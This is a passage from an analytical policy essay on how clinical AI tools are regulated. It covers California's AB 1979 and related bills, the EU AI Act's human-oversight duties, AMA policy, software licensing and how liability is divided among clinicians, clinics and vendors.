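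- What clinical function does the AI perform, for which patients and in what setting?
- What evidence shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails?
- What may it do, and what oversight does it need?
- Who is responsible for its risks and results?

The AMA recommends frequently reviewing the answers on evidence and oversight. This would address a gap in the FDA's exemption by making a tool's permitted role depend on how it performs in practice. The framework is also more open to independent software than the policy the AMA's delegates had adopted in June, which said AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously.

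Under the October framework, responsibility should depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Healthcare Dive's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that provider groups took that position in their comments to the FDA. In November, the AMA's delegates adopted a policy that vendors, manufacturers or distributors should be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA will also seek laws protecting physicians from liability if they don't use an AI tool or don't follow its recommendation.

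Such protection could make it easier for physicians to disagree with software, which independent review requires. But it might also protect those who ignore good advice without a reason, as clinicians often did with AI Consult's red warnings. If vendors become liable for more of the harm, the clinician's responsibility becomes a weaker argument for the exemption. Vendors would then have a stronger financial reason to test how physicians use their products.

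Congress may redraw the line. Senator Cassidy has released a draft of the PATIENT AI Act, which would divide oversight of AI health products between the FDA and ONC. The bill aims to tighten review of higher-risk tools and ease access to lower-risk ones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026). It would also let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis. The draft is open for comment until 1 December 2026.

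### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

In the United States, a professional's ability to review advice can take software out of device regulation. Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead requires human oversight for AI systems classed as high-risk, so developers can't avoid regulation by providing it. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, which is generally the case for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. If the antibiotic tool used AI, the Act would therefore probably cover all three versions, including the list.

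Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. To the extent appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 14, the system must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions.

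Awareness alone may not help much, since wrong advice still misled the Lahore physicians after their training. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that human overseers must catch, although regulators could reasonably ask for evidence that oversight is effective. Article 26 also requires hospitals and other organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The FDA's exemption places no such duty on hospitals, but US states have begun to consider duties for clinics, as in California's AB 1979.

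These EU requirements don't yet apply. National Law Review reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices.

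## California's AB 1979 and the rival proposals on licensing

Assembly Bill 1979 places duties on California clinics and hospitals that use clinical AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). The duties apply regardless of what the software's developer intended or whether the FDA considers the software a medical device.

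### What the law requires

The bill's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), applies to health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices. They must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. They also may not let AI independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people, or use it to direct, guide, supervise or instruct unlicensed staff in such a function. For example, a clinic couldn't use software to instruct a medical assistant on how to change a patient's insulin dose.

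The law defines a clinical decision support system as an AI system whose prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis aids clinical decisions about the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment. That covers sepsis alerts, triage scores and language models that advise physicians. "Timing of care" probably also covers software that only reorders a radiologist's list. "Provider" includes nurses and other licensed staff.

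The definition excludes appointment booking, reminders, patient education and payment processing, as long as the task doesn't itself require a licence. The law also exempts documentation and messages that involve no professional judgment, and it lets trainees use AI in supervised programmes. An AI scribe that writes down what the physician said is therefore exempt, but one that adds a diagnosis the physician never mentioned probably isn't. A separate part of the law extends California's medical confidentiality rules to businesses that offer health chatbots to consumers.

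The law's enforcement provisions are limited. Physicians who violate it answer to the state's medical boards. If a violation amounts to practising without a licence, the relevant board can ask a court to stop it. The law sets no fine of its own and names no regulator for a hospital that merely fails to protect its staff's judgment. It does leave the existing powers of licensing boards and enforcement agencies intact. The Medical Board of California expects only minor costs from the law, unless it has to seek an injunction.

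### How a ban became a duty to preserve an ability

The California Nurses Association, the union that sponsored the bill, had asked for much more. The text of 19 March 2026 would have banned AI "for any activity requiring the use of professional judgment", including assessing patients, educating them and handing them over to a colleague. According to the California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), the union rejected a "human-in-the-loop" model, in which AI makes the substantive decision and the clinician supervises or signs off. It wanted a "human in command" model, in which the professional remains the decision maker.

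The bill's author, Assemblymember Mia Bonta, cited the 2023 vignette study in which a biased model misled clinicians. The study gives good reason to doubt human review but weaker reason for a ban, because its clinicians did slightly better with a well-designed model than with no model.

The California Medical Association objected that the ban would cover tools used under a physician's direct supervision, including those that warn when a patient is deteriorating. That was a fair reading of the text. The ban would have stopped California clinics from using far worse tools, but also tools like Penda's AI Consult, which reduced errors in patients' records.

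An amendment on 9 April narrowed the bill's ban to AI that would "replace" professional judgment. A coalition of physicians, hospitals and health plans replied that "replace" was so vague that the bill would still effectively ban AI in health care. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) proposed another wording, which was added to the bill on 23 April. Clinics would have to ensure that no clinical decision was based solely on an AI system's output, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgment when reviewing and approving any decision based on that output.

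This text contained the clearest duty to review of any version. It also accepted the arrangement the nurses had rejected, in which a professional approves what the software proposes. Opponents included Epic and Kaiser Permanente, a large health system. According to the California State Assembly's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), their coalition said its members would have to list and reassess their existing tools, redesign or disable many functions, and create records to show independent judgment. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that nobody could tell which outputs counted as a "clinical decision".

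In *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, written for the state's hospital association, Farouk (2026) called the duty to "ensure" independent judgment "structurally unenforceable". He argued that a hospital would be legally responsible for something that only the individual practitioner can do or fail to do. He is right that a hospital can't make a physician think. But it decides how many cases she gets, what she sees on the screen and what happens to her if she disagrees with the software, and these largely determine whether she can judge a case independently.

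The July text met his objection by requiring "reasonable steps" to preserve an ability, and it added the ban on AI performing licensed functions independently. The California Hospital Association ended up neutral, according to its *Bill Tracker* (2026). In August the Medical Board's list of opponents, which it warned might be out of date, still included Epic and the technology group TechNet but not the California Medical Association. The Assembly approved the final text 66 to 10 on 27 August. Within days, members of the nurses' union were picketing Kaiser hospitals over the use of AI.

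Descriptions of the law tend to make it sound stricter than it is. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reported that the bill would require a doctor or nurse to have the final say. The law firm Holland & Knight's alert *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) says clinics must take reasonable steps to ensure that a provider "exercises" independent judgment, but the enacted text protects only the ability to exercise it.

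### A hundred approvals an hour

The difference matters most when one person approves a long queue. A physician who approves 100 AI-screened prescription requests an hour has an average of 36 seconds for each. If a careful check takes three minutes, she has time to check only 20 of them carefully. If five of the software's 100 recommendations are wrong and she picks the 20 at random, she will see one of the five errors on average. The other four will reach patients even if she catches every error in the requests she checks.

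Each version of the bill would have treated her differently:

| Text | What it would have meant for the queue |
|---|---|
| 19 March: no AI for activities requiring professional judgment | The clinic couldn't use AI to screen the requests. She would assess each one herself, at about 20 an hour. |
| 9 April: no AI that replaces professional judgment | Approving requests unread would probably be illegal, but the text didn't say how much reading was enough. |
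| 23 April: no decision based solely on AI output | She would have to judge every request and have some basis for approval besides the output. Approving a batch unread would be illegal. |
| Enacted: provider retains the ability to judge | The clinic must take reasonable steps to leave her able to examine and refuse any request. The text doesn't say that she must examine them. |

A critic of the clinic would still have two arguments under the enacted law. The first is that the clinic didn't take reasonable steps to preserve the physician's judgment. With 36 seconds per request, she can refuse any of them but doesn't have time to find out which ones she should refuse. The clinic would struggle to answer this if it set that pace, but the argument is much weaker if she chose the pace herself. The second is that software whose recommendations nobody reads is performing a licensed function independently,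 even if a physician's name is on the prescription. The clinic would reply that a licensed physician approved each recommendation. The law's text doesn't resolve this, so a licensing board or a court will probably have to decide.

The law sets no minimum time per case, no maximum queue and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. A fixed minimum time would not suit every case, since three minutes is too long for most vitamin renewals and too short for some blood thinners. Regulators could instead ask a clinic what share of deliberately planted errors its reviewers catch at their normal pace. A clinic that had never measured this would find it hard to claim that its reviewers can exercise judgment in 36 seconds.

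The physician must also meet the standard of care, whether or not she used AI. The clinic might therefore comply with AB 1979 while the physician commits malpractice, even though the clinic has more control than she does over the length of the queue.

The law does much less for patients whom software overlooks. A clinic that let software clear mammograms without a radiologist would probably violate the ban on independent performance, because reading a mammogram is a licensed function. But when sepsis software fails to issue an alert, it doesn't take over a task that anyone was performing. The nurse can still judge the patient herself, but nothing prompts her to do so. In the constructed example, the ten ill patients without an alert would gain little from the law.

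Newsom vetoed SB 903, which would have required licensed professionals to approve AI-generated diagnoses, treatment plans and triage in psychotherapy. According to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026), opponents argued that clinicians would constantly have to sign off on even routine AI activity. They had a point about routine activity, because a clinician who must approve everything has less time for the cases that need thought. Newsom considered the bill too broad but invited a narrower one.

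### The vetoed right to override

Even if the rules let a nurse override an alert, she cannot do so in practice if she expects to lose her job for it. AB 2575, by Assemblymember Liz Ortega, would have protected her. According to CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026), the bill declared that workers in direct patient care should be free to use their professional judgment within their scope of practice. It would have barred employers from retaliating against them, whether they relied on the software or declined to, and let them complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, who enforces employment law.

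The bill's supporters wanted to protect jobs as well as patients. In a press release from National Nurses United (2026), the president of the state's labour federation said the bill "ensures AI tools are controlled by humans and do not replace our jobs." Opponents also had interests at stake. California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), a coalition letter to the state Senate, argued that providers use AI to assist with care, not to make decisions. If so, a ban on punishing overrides should place little burden on employers.

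In April, a committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists and social workers, discussed a more serious objection, that the bill might shield employees from professional accountability and put all of it on the employer. Under a later amendment, workers must still meet the standard of care and exercise independent judgment. The amendment also limited the ban to retaliation "based solely on" a worker's decision to override or rely on the software.

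Holland & Knight report that Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September because its "solely based on" test was impractical and because the Labor Commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge standards of care.

A hypothetical case shows both problems. A nurse refuses to give the fluids that a sepsis protocol calls for, and the patient dies. The hospital dismisses her, citing the override, her late notes and an earlier complaint. If the override must be the only reason for the dismissal, she will almost certainly lose. If it need only be one of the reasons, the commissioner has to decide whether refusing the fluids was good nursing. A new bill could send that question to the nursing board or to independent clinicians and leave the employment question to the commissioner. Newsom praised the earlier bill's aims and urged the legislature to return to them.

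SB 947, another law he signed, gives clinicians partial protection. From 1 July 2027, it will prevent employers from disciplining or dismissing workers based on software output alone. A human must corroborate the decision with other evidence. A hospital that used software to score nurses by how many warnings they left unresolved would need to review the cases before punishing anyone. But a manager who reviewed them and disagreed with the nurse could still discipline her.

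### Bias duties in California and federal law

AB 1979 protects judgment about individual patients, but doctors reviewing patients one at a time corrected little of the bias in the care-management score. Under SB 503, which Newsom also signed, developers and the organisations that use their tools must, from 1 January 2027, make reasonable efforts to identify systems with known or foreseeable risks of "biased impacts", meaning worse access, care or outcomes linked to characteristics such as race, sex or age. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, and clinics must monitor the effects of the systems they use.

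Developers must also give clinics a statement of each system's intended uses and foreseeable risks. According to Holland & Knight, the accompanying documents must cover the training data, how well it represents different groups, the results of performance and bias tests, and recommended monitoring. Much of this resembles the federal disclosures that ONC is ending four days before SB 503 takes effect. Hospitals in other states could ask vendors for the same documents, since vendors will have to write them for California anyway.

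SB 503 and AB 1979 share a definition of clinical decision support, which was narrowed after July. The July text covered tools that inform decisions about the "provision, timing, or course" of patient care, which would clearly have included a score for choosing who gets a dedicated nurse. The enacted text covers the timing of care, diagnosis and treatment. Whether the law covers a tool like Impact Pro may therefore depend on whether enrolment in a care-management programme counts as treatment. It probably should, since the programme changes the care patients receive, but a vendor could argue otherwise.

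A federal regulation already forbids health providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers paper checklists and formulas as well as AI. The US Department of Health and Human Services issued it in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Since May 2025, these providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

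The duty to search for such tools would not have covered Impact Pro, which had no information about race, although the general ban on discrimination could still apply. SB 503 covers this case better because it concerns a tool's effects. The federal rule still appears to be in force, since ONC cited nondiscrimination rules when it ended its own disclosure requirements.

### Should software be able to hold a licence?

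California's law is written on the assumption that only people hold licences. The AMA's policy is likewise that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. But its October framework allows software a growing role by tying "clinical authority" to evidence and continued performance. The two positions are compatible if software can qualify to perform a particular task while a person or organisation remains accountable for it.

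The Cicero Institute, a think tank in Texas, has drafted a model act for state legislatures to adapt. It would license AI providers at levels up to full autonomy, at which software could treat patients without a physician's approval. Utah's pilot moves towards that for prescription renewals, but through a temporary waiver for one company.

There is a reasonable case for licensing software. Software can answer in a day the 3,000 or so test cases needed to rule out a serious error rate above one in 1,000, and no physician could answer that many in a licensing exam. A board could suspend a faulty program in every clinic at once. And for patients who can't get an appointment, the alternative to a licensed program may be no care.

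But a medical licence relies on more than an exam. A physician who passes is expected to recognise an unfamiliar case and ask for help, whereas software can be wrong about an entire group of patients without signalling any doubt. A vendor can also replace the tested software overnight, so a software licence would have to specify the version and lapse after major changes. Physicians also have a reason to be careful because losing a licence ends a career. For software, a state would need insurance and penalties large enough to deter carelessness by the company.

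The AMA has an interest in opposing licensing because it represents physicians, who would face competition from licensed software. In practice, its approach and a narrow AI licence might permit much the same things. They differ mainly in who decides what to permit. The AMA's framework is voluntary, and the clinics that use it would judge the evidence themselves, even though they may save money by giving software more authority. A licensing system would give that decision to a public body, which could demand independent tests and publish the results.

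AB 1979 rules out both routes for now. The ban makes no exception for performance, so a Californian clinic couldn't use AI to perform a licensed function independently, however good the evidence. This protects patients from clinics that overrate their tools. But if software became safer than hurried human review at some task, such as routine renewals, California would have to change the law before clinics could act on the evidence.

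### Who answers for a signature

If one of the four errors in the physician's queue injures a patient, the patient may sue the physician, the clinic and the vendor. California law already bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 2575 would also have ruled out the defence that a clinician's failure to override the software was a superseding cause, which is a later event that breaks the legal link between the defendant's fault and the injury.

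After the veto, vendors and hospitals can still argue that a clinician's mistake relieves them of responsibility, though the argument may not succeed. In negligence law, a later mistake usually doesn't break the causal link between the earlier negligence and the harm if the mistake was foreseeable, and experiments like the Lahore trial make it easy to foresee that physicians will miss some errors. AB 2575 would have barred vendors and hospitals from using the clinician's mistake as a defense, while leaving the clinician responsible for it.

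Those who want the signer to carry the liability can argue that she is the licensed professional, that she could have refused, and that she has no reason to read what she signs if signing has no consequences. Farouk's complaint about AB 1979 rests on a similar view, that only the practitioner can exercise judgment. The nurses' union answers that employers and vendors would use the reviewer as a scapegoat. The AMA also wants vendors to carry more of the liability.

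Making only the signing physician liable would work badly. In the queue of 100 requests, careful checking takes five hours of physician time, while approving one every 36 seconds takes one hour. The clinic would save four hours of paid work on every 100 requests and have no liability for the four mistakes that get through. The vendor would have little reason to reduce the original five errors. The physician would have the strongest reason to slow down, but the clinic may not allow it.

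If all the liability moved to the vendor and the clinic, a physician who had plenty of time could approve a dangerous drug without reading the file and not be liable. It seems fairer to hold her responsible for errors she had the time and information to catch, the clinic for the pace and the staffing, and the vendor for faults in the software and for risks it failed to disclose. To divide responsibility this way, a court would need records of how long she had for each case, what the screen showed her and which version of the software was running, which a clinic can start keeping before anyone is injured.
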